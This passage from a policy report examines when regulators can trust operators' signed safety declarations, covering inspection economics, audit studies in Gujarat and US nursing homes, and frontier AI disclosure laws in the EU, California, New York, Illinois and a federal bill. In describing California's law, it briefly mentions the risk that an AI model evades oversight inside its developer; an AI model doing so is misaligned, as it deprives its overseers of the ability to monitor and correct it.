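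Under such a commitment the penalty matters again, because a regulator that binds itself to an inspection rate slightly above s/F makes compliance the operator's best choice, and needs fewer visits when F is higher. The weakness of von Stengel's schedule is that the operator obeys partly because it can wait until the visit is over and then break the rule without risk. A regulator should therefore keep operators from knowing that they have had their last inspection, which is a reason to add some random visits to a fixed deadline.

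### What a signature is worth as evidence

Whether a signed declaration tells the regulator anything depends on who would refuse to sign it. Imagine that a fifth of applicants have no working safety system, that everyone with a system signs, and that a share a of those without one sign too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who has signed has no working system is:

0.2 × a / (0.2 × a + 0.8)

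If everyone signs, a is 1 and the chance that a signer has no system is 20%, the same as before anyone signed, so the regulator has learned nothing about which applicants are safe. The chance falls to about 11% if half of those without a system refuse to sign, and to 2.4% if nine in ten refuse.

This chance is q in the cost comparison, so the regulator can check later when signatures are informative. With the other numbers unchanged, the limit on T is 30 months if every applicant signs, 60 months if half of the unsafe applicants refuse, and 300 months if nine in ten of them refuse.

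The value of a falls only if signing is harder or riskier for an applicant without a system than for one with it. A penalty that satisfies the deterrence condition makes signing riskier for the unprepared applicant. Asking for something that only a prepared applicant can easily supply, such as the operator plan that New Zealand requires, makes it harder. If an applicant cannot start work without signing and does not expect anyone to check, it will sign whatever the form contains, so its signature is not evidence of safety.

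### Giving operators a reason to own up

Kaplow and Shavell made an economic case for relying on what people report about themselves, but those reports were confessions. In their model, people who admit to a harmful act pay a fixed sanction, and nobody examines them. Everyone else may be examined, and anyone caught pays a larger penalty. A person will confess if the fixed sanction is no more than the larger penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

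With a one-in-three chance of detection and a penalty of 150,000, an offender expects to lose 50,000 by keeping quiet. A sanction of just under 50,000 for confessing would bring offenders forward and deter offending about as much as before. The regulator would also have fewer operators to examine. If 200 of 1,000 operators are offenders and all of them confess, examining a third of the rest takes about 267 examinations instead of 333. People who dislike risk also benefit, because the sanction for confessing is certain.

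An operator that signs a safety declaration is claiming that nothing is wrong, not confessing to a harmful act. When Kaplow and Shavell allow for acts of differing seriousness, the authority examines people who report no harmful act more often than anyone else and never examines those who admit to the worst acts. Their theory is sometimes a good argument for self-reporting, but it does not support exempting operators from examination because they have signed a declaration.

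An applicant whose safety system is nearly ready often has to choose between signing the assurance anyway and missing the season. A better application form would let applicants list what is missing and start with fewer passengers or in calmer waters, and many would then probably tell the truth. The US defence department's conditional status for contractors works somewhat like this. The restrictions have to cost the operator less than the penalty it expects for hiding the gaps, or it will still hide them. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual penalty reductions for self-reporting were often too small.

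Processing reports also costs money, which can outweigh the savings when the harm is minor. For example, a regulator would not want every operator to report an out-of-date fire extinguisher.

### Operators that cannot pay

A company that owns 60,000 has no more reason to fear a penalty of 150,000 than one of 60,000. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that leaves them liable for $100,000 the same as one that leaves them liable for $30,000. As a result, they take too little care, and they take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all of the harm.

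The company with 60,000 expects to lose a third of that, or 20,000, by signing a false statement that saves it 50,000. Raising the fine to a million would make no difference, because the company can't pay more than it has. The regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to 83%, which would mean inspecting nearly everyone. Owners can also limit how much a fine can take from them, for example by putting each ship in a separate company.

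Shavell goes through several remedies, none of which he considers perfect:

- Compulsory insurance makes the operator pay for its risk through the premium. It works well if the insurer can see how careful the operator is and charge accordingly. If the insurer cannot, the operator may take even less care than before, because its own assets are no longer at stake.
- A minimum level of assets keeps out operators who could never pay. It also keeps out some who should be allowed in. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million would exclude owners who could easily pay for the average risk.
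- Making parent companies or shareholders liable helps if they have money and can control what the operator does.
- Prison can deter people who have nothing to lose financially, but it is expensive for society.
- Safety rules that an operator must meet before it starts do not depend on its wealth. The regulator has to know which rules to set, though, and an operator that follows them still does not pay for any harm that remains.

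The last remedy is verification before approval, provided somebody checks that the operator meets the rules. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) cites a similar result by Immordino and colleagues, who found that strict authorisation is best when harm is likely and fines are capped. A small company running a dangerous operation fits both conditions. A regulator may also feel most sympathy for such an applicant, because a long wait could ruin it.

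### Honest mistakes

None of these penalties would deter a person who sincerely believes a false statement is true. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that does not know a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. The owner of a tour boat may likewise have bought a thick safety manual and assumed it met the rules.

Suppose half of the untrue assurances in the original example are mistakes. A penalty that made every liar comply would lower q from 0.2 to 0.1, and a larger penalty could not lower it further. The limit on T would rise to 67.5 months, so a regulator would still have to check, but less urgently.

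Penalties can reduce mistakes indirectly by giving people a reason to check before they sign. Figueroa and colleagues cite earlier work by Shavell in which firms liable for any harm they cause investigate their own risks, if they can get a conclusive answer at a fixed cost. In their own, less encouraging model, a firm has limited resources to spend on developing its product or on finding out whether it is harmful. The regulator can act only once the product is on sale, and can fine the firm only with proof of harm.

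They find that rules which lead the regulator to act efficiently give the firm no reason to investigate. If expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products it knows nothing about, so a firm that discovers a danger is fined. If expected harm is large, the regulator bans unknown products and imposes the maximum fine on known ones, so the firm gains nothing by investigating. To get firms to investigate, a government has to accept some worse decisions by the regulator, such as lower fines when harm is large. Competition for a whole market makes each firm investigate less, because time spent looking for harm may let a rival win. However, several firms that each investigate a little may together discover more than one firm that investigates harder.

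Early visits are a better remedy for honest mistakes. An operator that has misread the rules has no reason to hide it, and will usually fix the problem when an inspector explains it. A short visit in the first few weeks could remove a good part of q at little cost, even if it did nothing about operators that lie. More precise wording would also help, since an owner is less likely to be wrong about whether the crew practised an evacuation last month than about whether the risks are as low as is reasonably practicable.

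### Conditions for provisional trust

A regulator has a good case for approving an operator before verification if it can meet the following conditions:

- The claim is specific and testable. The signer can tell whether it is true, and an inspector can show that it is false. A vague claim produces more honest mistakes and is hard to use against a liar.
- Exposure is bounded. Until the check, the operator works with limits on passengers, places or types of work that keep h low, and any harm it could do that stopping would not undo is small. If this condition fails, meeting the other five is not enough.
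- The check has a date, and the approval lapses if the operator has not passed by then. The date has to fall within the limit on T, using a cautious estimate of h. Some random visits before and after it keep the operator from preparing for a single day.
- A capable checker is available. It is independent of the operator, has enough staff to keep to the date, and can tell a working system from a well-written manual.
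- Penalties are credible. The penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the saving, after allowing for missed violations, false alarms and cases that nobody prosecutes. The operator, its insurer or its parent company can pay, and owning up costs less than being caught.
- The regulator can withdraw approval quickly. Figueroa and colleagues would let it ban a product without proof of harm only when expected harm is very large, and the same limit seems sensible here. The regulator also needs a plan for the customers and workers who will depend on the operator by then, or it may find that it cannot bring itself to use the power.

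## What studies find when operators' own reports are checked

Nobody has measured how often ferry operators sign untrue safety declarations. Researchers have come close to measuring how often American nursing homes misreport staffing and Indian factories misreport pollution, because those reports can be checked against payrolls or instrument readings. Others have studied how firms behave after they admit a violation or an inspector visits.

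### Staffing in nursing homes

US nursing homes used to report their own staffing to the federal government, which used the figures in its public star ratings. The reports covered only a short period around each home's annual inspection, and according to VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), officials rarely audited them. The government has since replaced them with the Payroll-Based Journal, in which homes file staffing data linked to payroll records for every day of the year.

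Researchers from Harvard and Vanderbilt compared the staffing levels reported by 15,399 nursing homes with payroll data from April 2017 to March 2018. They found that 70% of the homes had reported more staff than the payroll data showed, according to *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, an article in the trade publication McKnight's. The gap was widest at for-profit homes and narrowest at government-run ones. McKnight's also reported that Kaiser Health News had earlier found lower staffing in the payroll data at seven in ten homes, with an average difference of 12%.

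David Grabowski, one of the researchers, attributed the 12% gap partly to the change from self-reports to payroll records and partly to unusually high staffing around inspections. Daily staffing rises around an inspection and returns to normal after the inspectors leave, he said in Medical Xpress (2019). A home that brought in extra nurses for the inspection and counted them correctly reported truthfully on an untypical week. Because the old reports covered only that period, the comparison cannot separate such homes from those that counted wrongly, so the 12% does not measure lying. A penalty for false statements would not affect homes that counted correctly. A ferry crew could likewise catch up on its overdue drills just before a visit.

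Some homes probably made honest mistakes. Barbara Bowers, a nursing scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Public Radio that overstatement was sometimes deliberate, but that many homes did not keep track.

The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, points out that the payroll system still depends on what the homes report. Even so, 7% of homes reported falling below a federal staffing requirement on at least 30 days in 2018, and another 7% reported doing so on 16 to 29 days. Homes gave less flattering answers when they were asked for a daily record instead of a summary.

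Grabowski also urged the government to audit other measures that homes report about themselves, such as pressure ulcers and pain, according to McKnight's. Those measures can't be checked against payroll records, which makes them more like an operator's claim to have a working safety system.

### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

One remedy for unreliable self-reports is to require an outside auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how well this works when the operator chooses and pays the auditor.

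The trial took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered yearly audits of the plants most likely to pollute. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and water, and sent their findings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict on paper, since an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and the board could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

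Each plant hired its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost around 40,000. At the price plants paid, some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved a randomly chosen half of them to a new system:

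- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

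Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants that still hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. "Just under the limit" in the table means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
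| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust from boilers). The colleges found that only 41% did. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just under the limit, since a very clean result might look suspicious.

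The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, roughly a third of the readings that auditors reported as compliant were over the limit, compared with about a tenth under the new one. If q, the share of untrue assurances in the earlier cost comparison, took these values, the regulator could wait 15 months before checking under the old system and more than five years under the new one. This is only an illustration, because q is measured per operator and each plant files many readings.

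In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers found that these firms reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the fall was in water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, describes the overall fall as a 28% cut. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

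The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts and most of them remained over the limit. Accurate reports probably changed behaviour mainly at these plants because they were the most likely to face serious penalties. When the pollution board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

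### How much the payer matters

The researchers changed several things at once, so their trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting the plant choose its auditor. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a higher fee alone would let auditors keep the extra money, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

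Two findings give some indication of the separate effects. When bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution jumped under the new system but not under the old one. Tentative evidence also suggests that after a surprise re-check at one of the plants that had hired them, audit firms became more accurate at those plants. If so, re-checks can improve an audit even when the operator pays the auditor.

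Every plant in the trial had an auditor, so the trial does not show that a hired auditor is worse than none. But the board learned very little from hired auditors' reports, because they said nearly every plant met the particulate limit, whether or not it did. A written assurance that every applicant is willing to sign has the same problem. The board thought the audits were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

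Gujarat's audit system may have been unusually easy to reform, since the board, the auditors and the plants all said beforehand that the audits were unreliable. But the same conflict of interest appears in more reputable markets. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

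Reputation can counter this pressure. A large, well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal than a small firm selling cheap reports, and the researchers found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. This is a reason not to apply the 29% figure to the classification societies that audit ships, although the trial makes complaints about those audits harder to dismiss.

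About 30% of the plants in the trial did not submit an audit report in a given year, and the board left many of them unpunished. Accurate auditing does not solve this problem, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were less likely to submit reports.

The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, and the researchers tentatively valued the reduction in pollution at $7,300. But in a report for the trial's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), they said the estimates were so uncertain that there might have been no overall gain.

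### What happened to the reform

The pollution board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, and Gujarat introduced it in January 2015 after the High Court agreed. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But by 2019 the board had not begun on-site re-checks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the funder. Instead, its officials examined the auditors' reports. A former official said the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions.

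Gujarat therefore runs a weaker version of the system the researchers tested. Auditors there no longer need to please a plant to win its business. But an official reading the report is less likely than an engineer taking samples to catch an auditor who saves money by inventing readings.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes and did not adopt them. Then the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that require auditors to be randomly assigned to projects. The rules ban auditors from checking their own earlier work or having a financial interest in the project, and leave the audit fee to later guidelines. However, they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, so it is unclear whether a company can still pick its own auditor for some purposes. *The Environment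 Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Firms that report their own violations

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered lower penalties to firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. This resembles Kaplow and Shavell's scheme for confessions.

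In the published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators treated a firm's disclosure of its own violations as a sign that it was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources away from firms that disclosed. This trust seems to have been justified on average, since firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance.

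The average combines groups with different results. In a 2008 version of the paper, Toffel and Short reported strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases among facilities with clean records, but no such evidence among facilities with more problematic ones. Self-reported violations were therefore informative about firms that regulators already had reason to trust, which is little help in assessing a new operator.

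Many of the disclosed violations were also minor. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* describes an analysis by Pfaff and Sanchirico of cases filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999, in which over 90% of the disclosed violations involved reporting and record-keeping. Careful firms may have had nothing worse to disclose. But a firm could also admit to a late form in the hope that regulators would not inspect its storage tanks, and more firms would have reason to try this if regulators reliably rewarded disclosure with fewer inspections.

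Firms chose whether to report their own violations, so some of the improvement may have come from managers who were already cleaning up and reported as part of that effort. The firms also faced an agency that could inspect and fine them if they kept quiet. The results therefore support voluntary reporting alongside enforcement. They offer little evidence about what firms would report if nobody were likely to check, and none about declarations that all is well.

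### What an inspector's visit changes

California's workplace safety agency chose some of the sites it inspected at random, so researchers could measure the effect of an inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen.

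Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales and no damage to credit ratings. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports their estimate that extending such inspections nationwide would save about $6 billion. That estimate depends on inspections working as well elsewhere, and the researchers wanted more study of which kinds of business benefit most.

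Injury costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, so the average injury cost about 19% less. Inspections may have been especially good at preventing serious injuries, although a few very expensive claims can also shift an average this way. The injury data came from the workers' compensation system (HealthDay, *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs*), so the researchers did not have to rely on what employers told the inspectors.

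This comparison measures only the effect of being inspected. Both groups had been eligible for a random visit, so if that prospect made managers more careful, it did so in both groups and is not included in the 9%. The whole programme may therefore have prevented more injuries than the comparison shows.

A second experiment in Gujarat, run alongside the audit trial, was less encouraging. The pollution board's extra inspectors, mostly retired staff, visited a randomly chosen half of about 960 plants more often. These plants received an average of 3.1 inspections a year, compared with 1.4 for the rest. The board cited them for violations more than twice as often, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as closure or disconnection from electricity. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that the extra visits increased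 compliance only slightly.

The two results are compatible. The Californian researchers compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, while most plants in Gujarat could already expect a visit from the board. A manager probably learns less from a third inspection in a year than from the first. In Gujarat, a citation was also several steps away from a serious penalty. Australia's boat operators are closer to the Californian case. Many of them may go years without a visit, so the first inspection could do a lot of good.

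The Gujarat experiment also complicates the case for random inspections. When the board's officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers' simulations suggest that such targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random visits found fewer of the extreme polluters that the board was willing to act against.

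The board had poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have improved its choices. It therefore makes sense to spend most visits on operators that look dangerous and choose the rest at random to test that judgement.

### Applying the findings to rare disasters

These studies checked claims about pollution, staffing, environmental violations and workplace injuries, all of which come up often enough to measure. None checked claims about preventing disasters, so the size of an effect in one of them is a poor guide to its size on a ship or an oil platform.

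The findings about incentives should carry over better than the numbers. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient whether the subject is soot or evacuation drills. The temptation may be greater with drills, because they leave the auditor more room for judgement. Two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a crew understands its emergency plan, whereas when an engineering college measured the same chimney a few days after an auditor and got a very different result, someone had probably made a mistake or cheated.

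Re-checking can still help if the regulator turns part of the safety claim into something a second person can observe. A second auditor can count the crew members who know where to muster, test whether a valve closes, or compare the maintenance log with the state of the pump. Large differences between the two auditors' findings would show that one of them was unreliable. The second visit has to be unannounced, or the operator can prepare for it, as the nursing homes apparently did.

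It is much harder to show that any of this prevents disasters. If 409 operators, the number of inspected workplaces in California, each had a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster every month, they would be expected to have about 2.5 disasters over five years. If inspections prevented 9% of them, the expected number would fall to about 2.2, and nobody could tell that difference from luck. A trial would need around 300,000 operators in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, nearly ten times the number of commercial boats in Australia.

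A regulator of rare disasters therefore cannot wait for accident figures before judging its auditors. It has to check the auditors by repeating some of their work. Gujarat had still not put this part of the reform into practice four years after adopting the rest.

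## What frontier AI developers must state, and who checks it

As of December 2026, a company in the United States or the European Union can release a new frontier AI model without a regulator's approval. The laws in force require it to make statements about the model's risks, often as late as the day of release. Apart from some outside testing under a voluntary European code, no independent party has to confirm these statements first.

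An Australian ferry operator signs a written safety assurance to get permission to start operating. An AI developer doesn't need such permission, so the closest parallel is permission to stay on the market. The authorities hold a statement from the developer, and if it proves false, they can fine the company or, in Europe, make it withdraw the model.

### Release without approval

China comes closest to requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion have had to assess its security themselves and file its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, the internet regulator tests the service before accepting the filing. These tests mostly cover what a chatbot says, including about politics, so a pass is weak evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

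The nearest American equivalent is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which sets a policy of working "collaboratively with the private sector". It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. A government tester who found a serious fault in those 30 days could warn the developer, but the developer could still release the model.

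Three months later, the government had still not published the framework for these reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged the president to release it. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers look for or what a developer has agreed to by taking part.

The table compares the main laws, proposals and promises. A frontier AI framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models.

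| | Who makes the statement | What it covers | Who checks it | Before or after release | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Risks and safeguards, reported to the AI Office | Outside evaluators for some models; the Commission if it chooses | Evaluators before; the Commission usually after | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
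| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Framework, risk assessments and use of outside evaluators | No required independent check | Neither | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | No required independent check | Neither | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
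| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | After, for models already on sale | Fine |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Framework and risk assessments | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for very large developers | No release has to wait for either | Fine of up to $1 million per violation for each day |
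| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls and monitoring | An outside auditor or evaluator | No set time | No penalty under the accord |

### Europe's reports and outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act makes the developer responsible for evaluating the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

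A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, and developers that don't sign must demonstrate their compliance some other way.

A signatory writes a safety framework and then a report on each model, describing its risks and why the developer considers them acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 working days later. In either case, the developer can release the model before the AI Office has read the report.

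The code requires more outside checking than any American law now in force. As part of the risk assessment before release, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, and no more dangerous than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets developers release models without an outside test instead of waiting for an evaluator.

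The Commission said that during the first year it would not treat signatories who acted in good faith as having broken the code if they had not fully carried out every commitment. It also could not fine these developers until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A company that made a false claim in a report in August 2025 therefore faced no risk of a Commission fine for about a year.

Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. No American state has powers this strong over a frontier model. However, the Commission does not have to test every model or finish by a certain date, so a developer's report may go untested for as long as the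 model is on sale. Australia's boat regulator, AMSA, works on similar terms.

### California's published promises

California was the first state to legislate. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) announced the signing on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (California Legislature) requires a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it prevents theft of the model, and how it handles the risk that the model evades oversight inside the company.

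Developers must produce a transparency report for each new model before or at release. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but this does not require the developer to use them.

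Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover a period that the release report misses, because a company may use a model for its own research for months before releasing it. A ferry company has no such period, since it carries passengers from the first day of service.

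The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages it, and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a developer that sincerely but wrongly said its model was safe could still be liable if it had not tested the model properly.

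Legislators added the exemption while weakening the bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists it among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalty, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

A $1 million fine equals about 18 hours' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. If the attorney general had a one-in-three chance of discovering a false statement, the expected fine would be about $333,000, or six hours' revenue. That would do little to deter a developer that stood to gain a month's head start on its rivals. The actual deterrent is somewhat stronger, because one false report could contain several violations and the publicity might cost more than the fine. It is still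 much weaker than Europe's, where the maximum fine is never below €15 million.

SB 53 provides for no inspections, so the state depends largely on employees to find out whether a developer's statements are true. Suppose a developer reports that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, but leaves out that it cut the test short to meet a launch date. Readers of the report would see nothing wrong, but someone on the testing team would know. The law protects such employees if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

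The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who found the shortened test would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Employees also cannot report a failure that no one has noticed. If the whole team mistook a poor test for a good one, no one would report it, but an outside evaluator might quickly spot the problem.

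Governor Newsom reportedly signed two further bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns independent verification of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. A register makes auditors easier to find and gives people somewhere to complain about bad ones, but it does not by itself require any developer to hire an auditor.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law, but it requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. In both states, a written assurance can therefore go without an outside check indefinitely.

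Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. SB 315 makes large developers retain a third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the other requirements will be familiar to companies that already comply in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same core template with some additions, such as stronger internal whistleblower channels. Developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks of internal use, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

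The statements come due a year before the audits do. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the law's start as 1 January 2027 and the start of the audit requirement as 1 January 2028. Imagine a developer that publishes its framework on the first day and releases a new model two months later:

- 6 July 2026: the governor signs the law. (Latham & Watkins give 7 July.)
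- 1 January 2027: the developer publishes its framework.
- 1 March 2027: it releases the model with a transparency report.
- 1 January 2028: the audit requirement begins. The framework has stood for 12 months and the report on the model for 10.
- 31 December 2028: if one audit at any time in the year is enough, the first could finish as late as this. By then the framework has stood for 24 months and the report for 22.

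Most large developers will already have a framework by January 2027, because California has required one since January 2026. If a company uses the same document in California and Illinois, its promises will be two years old when the Illinois audit requirement begins, and could be three years old when the first audit ends.

A new shipping company that misses the deadline for its full audit has to stop operating its ships. Illinois does not issue AI developers a permit that could lapse, so a developer whose audit is late can keep selling its model, though it risks a fine.

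One practical reason for the delay is that few organizations can audit a frontier developer. If the duty had begun at once, companies might have had to queue for auditors, as American defence contractors did. An auditor also needs records of how the company has applied its framework, but three months of records are enough for a ship's audit. Illinois could have asked for a short early review to check that the framework was complete and the promised tests existed, followed by the full audit in 2028.

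Akerman describes the audit as a check of whether developers "are actually adhering to their stated protocols". If a developer promises in its framework to run one test for dangerous biological knowledge before each release, the auditor can confirm that it did, but may not have to say whether one test was enough or whether a model that passed is safe. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the change a move from transparency to verification, which is fair if verification means checking a company's conduct against its own promises.

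An audit of this kind may even tempt a developer to promise less, because it is easier to show that a company broke a commitment to ten demanding tests than a commitment to "appropriate testing." Publication limits the temptation, because customers, journalists and rival companies can see a framework getting weaker. In California, a large developer must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It is hard to predict how much these readers will notice or care. Once audits begin, they will also be able to read the results, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists publishing them among the requirements.

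Two other states have been more tentative. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Virginia ordered a study of licensed private verifiers in April 2026, and in May Connecticut authorised a pilot in which companies can volunteer to have their products checked. Fathom has spent two years developing and promoting this model, so its view that everyone is converging on the model deserves some scepticism.

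### The federal bill

The most detailed American plan for checking developers is a bill that has not become law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July 2026, with the backing of three members of Congress from each party. Its duties increase with company size. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

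Large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current "disclosure statement" on file with the Department of Commerce. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the official who receives it does not have to approve anything. The developer does not have to claim in it that the model is safe, whereas an Australian tour-boat company has to declare more about safety before it can start work.

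Elsewhere, the bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. Its ban on false statements is weaker than California's because it covers only the transparency report, and only statements that the developer *knows* to be inaccurate or to give a false impression. It would not cover a careless but sincere mistake. But each day that a violation continued would count as a new one, so a false report left online for a month could cost the developer $30 million instead of $1 million.

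#### Two kinds of check

The first check, like the one in Illinois, would require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

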